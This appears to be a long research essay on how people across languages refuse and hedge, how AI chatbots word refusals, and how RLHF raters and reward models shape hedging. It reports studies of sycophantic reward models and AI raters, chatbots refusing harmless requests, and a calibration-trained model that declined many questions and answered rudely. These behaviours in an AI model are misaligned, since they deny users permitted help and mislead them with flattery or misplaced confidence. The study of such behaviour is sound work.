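Japanese learners who knew more English didn't necessarily refuse in a more American way. One less advanced learner in New York turned down the boss's invitation with "I'm very very sorry, I can't go." A more advanced learner wrote "I am very delighted and honored to be asked to attend the party", followed by "but". The less advanced group used direct expressions such as "I can't" in an average of 6 of the 12 scenes, compared with 2.1 for Japanese people writing in Japanese, so their directness probably came from limited English. The advanced learners knew enough English to express Japanese formality in it.

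Takahashi and Beebe conclude that transfer grows with proficiency, but their evidence is mixed. Counts of how learners ordered the parts of their refusals weakly supported this conclusion in New York. The counts slightly favored the opposite conclusion in Japan, where Takahashi and Beebe doubted that the two groups differed in proficiency. *Refusal strategies among Chinese learners of Japanese and English* reports that in most later studies, too, more proficient learners tended to transfer more, although other researchers look for the main cause in other factors.

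All this concerns how people refuse. If they expect the refusals they read to follow the same form, a Japanese user who is fluent in English may understand every word of a refusal and still find it cold because it doesn't begin with an apology. The chatbot can't easily tell that this user needs anything different, because their English is good.

### How people read one another's refusals

For *The pragmatics of refusals in English and Japanese*, Ebsworth and Kodama (2011) had eight pairs of Japanese women and eight pairs of American women act out a scene in which one refused the other's request, and then interviewed them. The American women frequently offered another plan and spoke of the importance of honesty. The Japanese women often implied their refusal by postponing the matter. Japanese informants found some of the American refusals impolite, while Americans found the postponements problematic.

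*Perception of impoliteness in refusal and response to it by native speakers* shows that a reputation for politeness is a poor guide to what will offend people. In the study, 90 English speakers and 120 Persian speakers rated the same eight refusals, translated for the Persian group, from 1 (not impolite at all) to 5 (totally impolite). The two groups gave similar ratings to the mildest refusals but not to some of the harshest. When a boss answered a request for promotion with "I would never dare to ask for a promotion if I were you," English speakers rated the reply 4.19 on average and Persian speakers 2.71. For a waiter's angry rejection of a customer's apology, the averages were 4.10 and 3.15.

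The study concludes that English speakers found three of the refusals impolite and Persian speakers none. "None" is too strong, because an average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 5 means a good many Persian speakers objected to the waiter. The scale was also confusing, since "a little impolite" came below "neither polite nor impolite". The English speakers were also 13 years older on average and answered through social networks, whereas the Persian speakers were mostly friends of the researchers and friends of friends.

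Still, the gap of about 1.5 points over the promotion is large, and it runs against the stereotype. Persian speakers took less offence at a rude boss, even though Persian has the elaborate politeness ritual of taarof. The study found that power and social distance mattered more to them when judging impoliteness, so they may have tolerated more rudeness from a boss than they would from a stranger. It isn't clear how much they would tolerate from a chatbot.

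### How models refuse

The most detailed study of the wording of AI refusals is by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They sent 200 harmful requests, spread over 14 categories, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team, which gave them 3,200 responses. They then coded the responses in three layers:

| Layer | What it records | Results |
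|---|---|---|
| Action | Whether the model did what the user asked | Fully 17%, partly 4%, not at all 77% (a safety filter blocked most of the rest) |
| Reason | Why the model says it won't | Ethics 70%, no reason 23%, company policy 6%, inability 1% |
| Form | How it words the refusal | Explicit 90%, implicit 10%, plus features such as apologies and alternatives |

The percentages for reason and form cover only responses that did none of what the user asked. An explicit refusal directly negates the action, as in "I can't help with that", while an implicit one leaves the reader to infer the refusal, as in "I don't feel comfortable".

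A refusal that cites policy, such as "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that", puts the responsibility on a rule, while one that cites ethics, such as "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical", puts it on the request and, by extension, the person who made it. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, whereas GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own.

Li and colleagues found that AI refusals contain almost none of the softening that people use. Only 3% of refusals put an explanation before the "no", and none contained a hedge such as "I don't think I can do this". In OpenAI and Anthropic models, the share of refusals with an apology fell from more than 90% in models released in early 2024 to between 0 and 4% by early 2026. Apologies persist elsewhere, as in Qwen3-32B, which apologised in 61% of its refusals.

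Models mostly made up for a refusal by offering other help. In 55% of refusals they proposed another topic or task, and in 39% they supplied something useful, such as safety information.

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to code the responses after checking it against 100 hand-coded ones. It matched the human labels 94% of the time on the main reason for refusal, but only 83% of the time on whether the model had offered an alternative, so the 39% figure is less certain. The check also couldn't test whether GPT-5.5 would detect a hedge, because none of the refusals had been hand-coded as hedged. Claude Opus 4.8, coding the same sample, labeled one as hedged. Hedged refusals are evidently very rare but may not be entirely absent.

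The human and AI figures can be put on the same footing by asking how often each part would appear in 12 refusals:

| Part of the refusal | Japanese, in Japanese | Americans, in English | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct "no" or "I can't" | 2.1 | 4.1 | 10.8 |
| Regret or apology | 4.4 | 3.1 | 0 to 0.5 (OpenAI and Anthropic, early 2026) |
| Reason | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| Offer of an alternative | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.6 |

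The comparison is rough because the human scenarios involved parties and broken vases, while the models were refusing harmful requests, where firmness makes more sense. The coding rules also differed. But the models were so much more direct than either group that both Americans and Japanese people might notice.

Models gave reasons for refusing about as often as people did, but the reasons were different. Someone who declines dinner because they have theatre tickets is explaining their own plans, so nobody needs to feel criticised, whereas a refusal on ethical grounds is about what the user wanted. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, found that chatbots tended to apologise first and then raise the stakes by moralising. Dropping the apology makes such a refusal less polite, but also removes some of the inconsistency between apologising to users and moralising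 at them.

The stated reason for a refusal may not be the real one. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce the same encyclopedia text. GPT-4.1's refusals of material related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025, although the material hadn't changed. A change in OpenAI's moderation is the most likely cause, but a user who saw a refusal couldn't have known that.

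Models varied their refusals by subject. They showed the most sympathy when a request involved suicide or self-harm, yet around 40% of those refusals presented the request as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that clinical guidance calls for a nonjudgmental attitude, since people who are suicidal or self-harming often already feel ashamed. Some expressions of concern could also offend. When a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 apologised, refused, and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were thinking of harming others. The coders counted this as empathy, but the user might take it as a suggestion that they were mentally ill.

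Li and colleagues compared models by maker, size, age and whether they reasoned before answering, but not by language. They studied only what the models wrote, so their findings can't show whether anyone felt judged.

### One refusal in three wordings

Many requests that models decline are harmless. Suppose a man describes a rash on his side and asks a chatbot to tell him definitely whether it is shingles. The chatbot could decline in at least three ways:

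- **Blunt:** "I can't diagnose you."
- **Apologetic:** "I'm sorry, but I'm afraid I can't say for certain what this is."
- **Implied:** "Rashes like this can have many causes, and a doctor would want to look at it."

Each wording can go wrong in several ways:

| Wording | As an insult | As inability | As a "no" still open to discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | He shouldn't have asked, or doesn't deserve an explanation | This chatbot knows too little medicine, so a better one could tell him | "Can't" refers to a rule, and he might talk the chatbot round |
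| Apologetic | The apology is a formula from a machine that can't be sorry | It has no idea what the rash is | It has a good guess and will share it if he presses |
| Implied | It is avoiding his question because it thinks he can't take the answer | It knows only general facts about rashes | It hasn't refused, and needs more details before it can answer |

Some of the trouble with the blunt version comes from the English word "can't", which covers both inability and prohibition. A German translator could write *ich kann nicht* ("I am not able to") or *ich darf nicht* ("I am not allowed to"). If the chatbot isn't able to diagnose him, he needs a doctor, but if it isn't allowed to, he may try to get round the rule, suspecting that it could diagnose him.

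Readers who take a refusal as "still open to discussion" are sometimes right. The man asked for a definite diagnosis, and a chatbot that won't give one may still list likely causes. The words "for certain" in the apologetic version suggest this, but a reader who takes the whole sentence as politeness will miss that and give up too early.

The implied version carries the greatest medical risk. Shingles treatment works best when it starts early, and a man who spends two days giving the chatbot more details has lost time that a plain "no" would have saved him. Ebsworth and Kodama's interviews suggest that an American reader is more likely than a Japanese reader to miss the implied refusal, and that a Japanese reader is more likely to find the blunt version rude. Even this is uncertain, because someone who easily recognises a refusal by postponement in Japanese may not recognise an English one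 worded as medical advice.

### How users react to AI refusals

In experiments on the style of AI refusals, people consistently dislike a bare "no". In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles: a brief denial with no reason, a factual refusal, an opinionated refusal and one that diverted the user to something else. One of their two studies tested refusals due to technical limits, and the other tested refusals due to social policy. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

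Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States each rate eight replies on 7-point scales. Participants played a role with either a harmless or a malicious purpose, such as asking for classic jokes to put in a coffee-table book or to use against a group of people. The replies came in five styles: a direct refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal with an offer of related help, partial compliance and full compliance.

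Participants liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone malicious. Among the other styles, direct refusals did worst and partial compliance did best, with less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal. Participants' reactions depended most on whether the reply matched what they had expected, and their assigned purpose made hardly any difference.

Partial compliance in this study meant general information that looked cooperative but was deliberately vague and never stated a refusal. It is therefore an implied "no", much like the Japanese postponements that Americans found problematic in Ebsworth and Kodama's study. One reason Americans liked it here may be that they rated each reply immediately and never had to act on it. The man with the rash might also rate a pleasant paragraph about skin conditions highly, and only later realise that it hadn't told him whether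 he had shingles.

How often a model refuses matters too. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions with answers from an AI. Some answers were right and some were false. In four of the five groups of participants, two or four of the answers were refusals. In these, the AI said only that it was unable to answer, or added that it had found too little or conflicting information.

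| Satisfaction with refusals (1 to 5) | No reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals in 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals in 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but when they were frequent the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. In every group that saw refusals, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. When a system sometimes declined to answer, people rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

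This last result is bad news for developers who hope users will take an occasional refusal as a sign of care. Within the sample, people with a stronger dislike of uncertainty also gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused.

Zheng and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, as did Nahar and colleagues, 96.5% of whose participants were native English speakers. Zheng and colleagues caution that perceptions may differ across cultures. No published study seems to have shown the same AI refusals to speakers of different languages and compared their reactions. The claim that people from different linguistic cultures read AI refusals differently is therefore inferred from how people refuse one another and from a few small studies of how they judge human refusals.

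The inference is plausible, but a missing apology could matter less or more from a chatbot than from a colleague. It might matter less if people don't expect a machine to protect their face. But Japanese participants in the 1990 study apologised especially often to people above them, so a Japanese user who regards the chatbot as a servant might miss the apology more.

### The case for bluntness and the case for softening

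The main argument for a blunt refusal is that people will recognise it. People reading in a second language may miss an implied "no", and a translator can turn one into a promise, as in the story about Sato. "I can't" is also among the first refusals that learners master, judging by how heavily the less advanced group in New York relied on it. A clear refusal lets people look for help elsewhere, and gives someone with a harmful request less reason to think that another attempt will work.

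The main argument for softening refusals is that models sometimes turn down harmless requests by mistake, and a person who asked in good faith has reason to resent a lecture. Users who feel insulted may stop using the chatbot or switch to a less careful one. In a conversation about self-harm, feeling judged could do much more damage.

The strength of each argument depends on the readers. Suppose that out of 100 readers in one linguistic culture, a soft refusal leaves 10 unaware that the model has refused and offends 1, while a blunt refusal leaves 1 unaware and offends 16. Bluntness then prevents 9 misunderstandings but offends 15 more people, which is worthwhile if a misunderstanding is at least 1.7 times as bad as an offence. In a second culture, a soft refusal leaves 2 unaware and offends 1, while a blunt one leaves 1 unaware and offends 31. There, bluntness prevents 1 misunderstanding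 but offends 30 more people. It might still be right for the man with the rash, but hardly for someone who wanted a joke. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any pair of languages.

The two aims conflict less than the labels suggest, because a refusal has several parts and only one of them has to be blunt. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, adding a reason to an unchanged statement that the AI was unable to answer raised satisfaction when refusals were rare. The chatbot could tell the man: "I'm sorry, I can't tell you whether this is shingles, because a description isn't enough to go on. Please see a doctor today, since treatment works best early." This reply refuses clearly and includes an apology, a reason and an alternative. The reason concerns the evidence rather than the man's conduct, so he has less cause to feel accused.

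## Whose reading the raters train into a model

A chatbot learns its hedges, courtesies and refusals partly from raters who compare answers and pick the ones they prefer. If most raters share a linguistic culture, their reading of "I think" could become the default for everyone. It is hard to tell how much of a chatbot's wording comes from the raters' culture, because training text, written instructions and AI-generated ratings can produce the same habits.

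### From one choice to a habit

Suppose a rater chooses between two replies to the baker, "The permit takes about six weeks" and "I think the permit takes about six weeks." If several people judge the same pair, developers combine their choices before training the reward model, as Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used raters' choices to train DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. Raters read an unfinished dialogue with several possible next lines and chose the best one, which then became part of the dialogue.

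Reward models usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point raises that to 73%, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the raters' recorded choices are as probable as possible. If hedged answers win a share p of their comparisons with plain ones, the best-fitting difference is:

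r_hedged − r_plain = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

In an invented example, 80% of raters come from a group that picks the hedged answer 30% of the time, and 20% come from a group that picks it 70% of the time. The hedged answer wins 38% of all comparisons (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), so the reward model scores it 0.49 points lower than the other answer. A model trained only on the larger group would score it 0.85 points lower, and one trained only on the smaller group would score it 0.85 points higher.

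In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot (the *policy*, in technical writing) to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. The ideal result is:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β)

Here π₀ is the probability that the chatbot gave answer y to question x before this training, π is the probability afterwards, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot started out hedging half of its answers, a score difference of −0.49 would have these effects:

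| Strength of the penalty (β) | Answers hedged after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |

When the penalty strength β is 1, the chatbot hedges as often as the raters chose hedged answers. With a weaker penalty, it hedges far less than either group of raters wanted. Every user gets this chatbot, including those who share the smaller group's preferences.

Combining judgements can exaggerate the majority's preference too. If five raters from this pool judge each pair and the developer records only the majority's pick, the hedged answer wins 28% of pairs instead of 38%, and the learned difference nearly doubles, to −0.93.

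A reward model can learn the groups' preferences separately instead of blending them. Its input includes the question as well as the answer, so if the smaller group compared answers in Japanese and the larger group in English, the model could learn to score hedges differently in the two languages. When both groups rate English answers, the input usually doesn't show whose preference applies.

### Where the raters lived

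*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compared PRISM's raters with those in five earlier projects. Two were OpenAI's, one on summarising text and one on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Two were Anthropic's, one on helpful and harmless answers and one on attempts to provoke harmful ones. The fifth was Sparrow.

| Project | People who gave details | US | UK | Philippines | Bangladesh | Elsewhere |
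|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | 21 | 60% | 7% | 7% | 0% | 27% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 19 | 17% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 39% |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless (2022) | 28 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic, harmful answers (2022) | 115 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepMind, Sparrow (2022) | 533 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 26% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

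Three of the five earlier projects drew all of these raters from a single English-speaking country. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless project, 28 Americans supplied more than 80% of the feedback, so they largely determined what counted as a good answer.

Most of the InstructGPT raters whose countries are known lived outside the West. The percentages in the paper's table match answers from 18 people: four in the Philippines, four in Bangladesh, three in the United States and one in each of seven other countries, including Albania, India and Zimbabwe. The project had 40 raters, so the countries of more than half are unknown. The table records where people lived, which is only a rough guide to their linguistic culture.

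These older figures don't show who rates answers for today's leading chatbots. Coyne finds that technical reports often explain choices about raters only partly, or not at all. Meta gave much fuller details for Community Alignment, a public dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Its 3,603 raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and earned between $28 and $90 an hour. But Meta released the dataset for research, and different people may rate answers for its products.

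### What raters and reward models prefer

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 before and after RLHF to find when in training models become confident. The earlier versions produced more hedges than strengtheners, and the RLHF versions did the reverse.

In four public sets of ratings, including Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and OpenAI's summaries, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the answers that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners were also slightly rarer in chosen answers (2.72% against 2.95%). In direct comparisons, raters picked plain answers about 9% more often than answers with a hedge or a strengthener.

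A reward model trained on these datasets penalized hedges much more than the raters did. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain wording an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain wording and hedges means that plain wording should beat a hedge 99.7% of the time. The raters' 9% preference corresponds to a gap of less than 0.4 points, however the 9% is counted. The test may account for part of this difference, because Zhou and colleagues scored short openings such as "I think it's", while reward models learn from complete answers. But if the real gap is at least a tenth of the measured one, the model still penalized hedges more than the raters did.

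Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one from Zhou and colleagues' study and the top model in a public ranking. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy in scoring them above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the one without the hedge higher. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models also gave the same answer a higher score when a higher confidence rating followed it, even if raters had originally rejected the answer.

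Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias against hedges without retraining the models. They averaged a model's internal activations separately for hedged and plain answers, took the difference as the "hedging" direction, and removed that component before the model calculated a score. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%, so a reward model evidently doesn't need to penalise hedges to identify good answers.

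The bias towards agreement was harder to remove. As Fein and colleagues recount, Sharma and colleagues had found in 2024 that models trained on human preferences often rank an answer that agrees with the user above a correct one. Fein and colleagues repeated the test using only questions that each reward model got right on its own, then added a suggestion from the user:

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
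|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Removing an "agreement" direction made the models less likely to agree with users who were wrong, but it either did the same for users who were right or caused other problems.

The three Skywork models went through the same training process but started from different language models, and they favor a wrong suggestion at rates from 24% to 43%. The raters can't explain that difference, so how much a reward model favors agreement depends partly on the language model it started from.

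*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models preferred agreeable answers about as strongly as human judges did, so the models may mostly reflect a human preference for agreement. With hedges, however, they seem to turn a slight human dislike into a strong one.

None of this shows that the preference is specific to a particular culture. Zhou and colleagues examined ratings that came at least partly from Americans, but didn't compare those raters with anyone else.

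### Preferences in different countries

PRISM is one of the few datasets that could show such a difference. Kirk and colleagues had people born in 75 countries write to 21 models from 2023 or earlier and rate each reply, up to four at a time, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". About 99% of the text is in English, so the data vary by country but hardly by language.

The models' rankings varied with where participants came from. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. But the dataset includes only 60 people born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, 91 of them in South Africa, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave quite different rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, and the rankings changed with the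 topic, so a regional difference may reflect what people asked about.

Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered ratings, and that phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" did too, though less. Together with formatting and length, these features explained only 6% of the variation in ratings. The analysis pooled all participants and left out hedges, so it can't show whether South Africans mind a hedge or a refusal more than Americans do.

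Another of their experiments resembles training more closely. They let small groups of participants choose one model for everybody, then checked how the rest of the population had rated it. Groups of 100 American men tended to choose models that suited the US population less well than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white Americans chose well for the population as a whole, but their choices suited non-white participants less well than those of mixed groups. This supports the idea that a narrow group of raters can impose its taste on others. But the groups chose among finished models, and the experiment covered differences within the United States and Britain, not between countries.

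In a larger comparison of countries, Zhang and colleagues had 15,000 people in the five Community Alignment countries choose among four replies to everyday requests, mostly in their own languages. Three of the replies reflected different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a rater's country reveals little about which reply they will pick. The English replies of 21 models matched the preferences of only 41% of people. These findings concern values, however, and people who disagree about religion may still react the same way to hedges such as "I think".

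The study also found a problem that recruiting more raters won't solve. Raters can choose only from the answers they see, and the models usually produced four answers with much the same values. When Zhang and colleagues used such answers to train models towards particular values, the trained models beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. When the researchers instead asked a model for four deliberately different answers and trained on those, the trained models won around 70–90% of the time.

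Wording could work in the same way. If every reply shown to the raters opens with "Great question", their choices can't count against the phrase, even if they all dislike it. A developer could then hire raters in 50 countries without changing how the chatbot words its replies.

### Choices without a settled preference

A rater who has to choose between "six weeks" and "I think six weeks" may not prefer either. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't reflect a real preference. People often answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

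Some participants in PRISM rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of these ratings (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and another with the same meaning at 0.

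Purely random choices would weaken a habit rather than create one. In the invented example, hedged answers won 38% of comparisons. If raters had decided half of the comparisons at random, hedged answers must have won 26% of the rest. Without the random choices, the reward model would have learned a difference of −1.05 instead of −0.49.

But the inconsistency was partly systematic. The more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms raters judged requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Demographic characteristics were weak predictors of inconsistency, so these results are not a reason to trust one group's ratings over another's.

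Raters from different cultures may also interpret the instructions differently, which makes their ratings harder to compare. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Repeating questions will not reveal this difference, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "supportive" will answer consistently. If raters in Brazil chose more agreeable answers than raters in France, the raters in Brazil might like agreement more, or the two groups might have understood the question differently.

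Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the problem. They also argue that a bias in one direction would not average out in a large dataset. They accept that nobody yet knows how much this affects finished models, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. A hedge is a small difference between two otherwise equal answers, so ratings of it are probably among the least stable.

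### Other sources of the same habits

Models learn to hedge from the human writing in their training text before any rater sees their answers. This text can't easily explain why chatbots hedge so little in English, because Zhou and colleagues found more hedges before RLHF than after it. It may better explain why hedging differs between languages. GPT-4o's marked answers, for example, contained far more hedges in Japanese than in English. If a dislike of hedges among English-speaking raters had carried over fully to every language, the Japanese answers should have contained few hedges too. It seems that Japanese writers' hedging habits survived RLHF, or that Japanese raters helped preserve them.

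Raters often apply somebody else's judgement. Coyne quotes the InstructGPT researchers as saying "we are aligning to our preferences". The researchers wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and generally rejected applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

An invented example shows how such a test can undo the effect of recruiting widely. Suppose that in half the test pairs the choice is between a hedged answer and a plain one, the researchers always prefer the plain one, and applicants agree with them on 95% of the other pairs. An applicant who picks the hedged answer 30% of the time agrees with the researchers on 82.5% of all pairs and is hired. An applicant who picks it 70% of the time agrees on 62.5% and is likely to be rejected. If fewer than about 30% of the test pairs involved this choice, both would pass.

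InstructGPT's raters in Manila or Dhaka may therefore have passed on the taste of researchers in San Francisco. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless project instead used raters who lived in the United States, let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and didn't select them for agreement. Both projects could have produced a chatbot with American habits, but the raters' own culture would have been the main reason only in Anthropic's.

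Some guidelines determine a chatbot's wording directly. Sparrow had 23 rules, including bans on claiming to have opinions and on giving financial advice. Glaese and colleagues trained a separate reward model to predict when an answer broke a rule, and used its scores alongside those based on raters' preferences. A model trained like this will decline to recommend shares wherever its raters live. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that managers and clients often decide which values raters should put first. A change in guidelines would also explain the rapid decline of apologies in refusals more easily than a change in the raters' culture would.

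Developers increasingly use AI feedback, in which a language model ranks the answers, sometimes according to a written list of principles. This costs much less than human feedback, and Coyne cites early studies in which it worked about as well or better.

AI raters don't necessarily share human raters' dislike of hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4V rated answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. "Appears to be" and similar phrases occurred 381 times in preferred answers and 206 times in rejected ones. Caution may suit image descriptions better than answers about capital cities, so the result might not hold for ordinary questions. AI raters may make excessive agreement worse, since *Flattery, Fluff,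 and Fog* found that they favoured sycophantic answers more strongly than people did.

It isn't clear whose standards of politeness an AI rater follows. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings of politeness and offensiveness with those of human raters. The data included the human raters' gender, race, age, occupation and education but not their nationality, so the comparison can't show whether the models' politeness ratings are closer to those of Americans or Indians.

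All the comparisons in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset are in English, as are 99% of those in PRISM. Both datasets therefore contain almost no direct evidence of how a Hindi speaker would judge a Hindi hedge, and a reward model trained on either has to extrapolate from English. This could cause differences in sycophancy between languages even if every culture had the same preferences.

Community Alignment contains much less English, with 66% of its comparisons in other languages. But a developer who adds ratings by Hindi speakers changes both the mix of cultures among the raters and the amount of Hindi data, so either change could be the cause if the chatbot's Hindi then improves.

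To isolate the effect of raters' culture, researchers would have to give raters from different cultures the same answers, in the same language and with the same instructions, then train a separate model on each group's choices. None of these studies did so. Kirk and colleagues' participants came from different countries, but they also asked different questions and saw different replies. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the preferred answers in their training experiments. Raters' culture therefore plausibly affects how chatbots hedge and agree, but the size of that effect is unknown.

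## Adapting the wording to the reader or keeping one standard

Developers can try to fix a misreading without knowing whether it comes from raters, translation or culture. The fixes range from printing a number to training a model against a simulated reader. Most raise the question of whether a chatbot should word the same answer differently for different people.

### Numbers and tables of hedges

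The simplest remedy is to print "about 70%" after "probably", since printed ranges brought readers of IPCC sentences closer to the intended meaning. A chatbot needs a source for that number, however, and in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, percentages that the models wrote themselves were the worst calibrated of the four measures. A developer would do better to use another source, such as how often the model repeats an answer when asked several times. Long answers are harder to label. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that cues on individual claims help people notice doubt, but people still have to decide which doubtful parts matter for their task.

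A table of hedges works in the other direction, starting from a number and looking up words that readers take to mean it. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built one for English. In the version that worked best, a model answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree becomes its raw confidence. A correction learned from questions with known answers then adjusts this figure:

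μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b)

Here μ is the raw confidence, logit(μ) is log(μ ÷ (1 − μ)), σ turns the result back into a probability, and w and b are fitted to the data. For example, if w is 1 and b is −0.85, a raw confidence of 70% becomes 50%. The system then finds the five hedges in the table that best match the corrected confidence, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

On three sets of English questions, this reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%, and it worked better than telling the model to hedge or giving it the corrected confidence without the table. But the same three small language models supplied the readings in the table and judged the rewritten answers. Yeh and colleagues compared these models' judgements with human ratings of English phrases. No people read the rewritten answers, though, so the result mainly shows that the system can write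 for those three models.

Native readers could supply the readings instead. Terranova and colleagues spent £980 on readings of 560 phrases by about ten people each, or £1.75 per phrase. At that price, 500 phrases in each of 40 languages would cost £35,000, which is little for a large developer. Finding the readers could be harder, because the study covered languages whose speakers were easy to recruit online.

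Such a table would change how a chatbot translates. To convey a 70% chance that an answer is right, the chatbot should write "likely" in English but "very likely" in Chinese, if most Chinese readers interpret the two terms as the students in Jinan did.

No table will suit every reader of a language, because readings vary substantially between individuals, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes. Developers can reduce the problem by choosing phrases that readers agree on. For instance, they could leave out the Japanese double hedges, which Terranova and colleagues' annotators disagreed about.

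### Training against a simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on how a listener responds to their answers. A speaker model wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, the listener, saw each reply with the answer itself blanked out, so it had to decide from the wording whether to accept it. Training then taught the speaker to prefer some outcomes to others:

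(right, accepted) = (wrong, rejected) > (right, rejected) > (wrong, accepted)

In this ranking, misplaced trust is worse than misplaced doubt. For good outcomes, the speaker has to sound sure when it is right and unsure when it is wrong.

Five people then judged answers from Mistral 7B before and after training, using only questions whose answers they didn't already know. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, but nearly the same number of right answers (31 and 30). Some of the improvement probably came from the trained model answering fewer questions. In a separate automatic test, it gave no answer to 25% of questions, compared with 0.8% before training.

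Training also affected the model's politeness. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, the trained model answered "December", stated 100% confidence and gave its reason as "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The training did not penalise rudeness, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues leave politeness to future work.

Since the listener is a separate model, a developer could replace it with one that reads hedges as Japanese readers do. Someone would first have to check that it does, because models can read such words differently from people, as GPT-4 did with "likely". *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), which trains a model against a simpler simulated reader, argues that reading is "not a fundamentally hard task", using the example of a text that lists possible answers with percentages. Working out how sure *da to omou* sounds is harder than finding "70%" in a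 text, which is easy in any language.

Participants in Rathi and colleagues' study relied more on Japanese answers than on English ones for every kind of confidence marker. If the listener's task in training were to copy these participants, it would accept more wrong answers in Japanese, so training would teach the model to sound less sure in Japanese than in English about the same answer.

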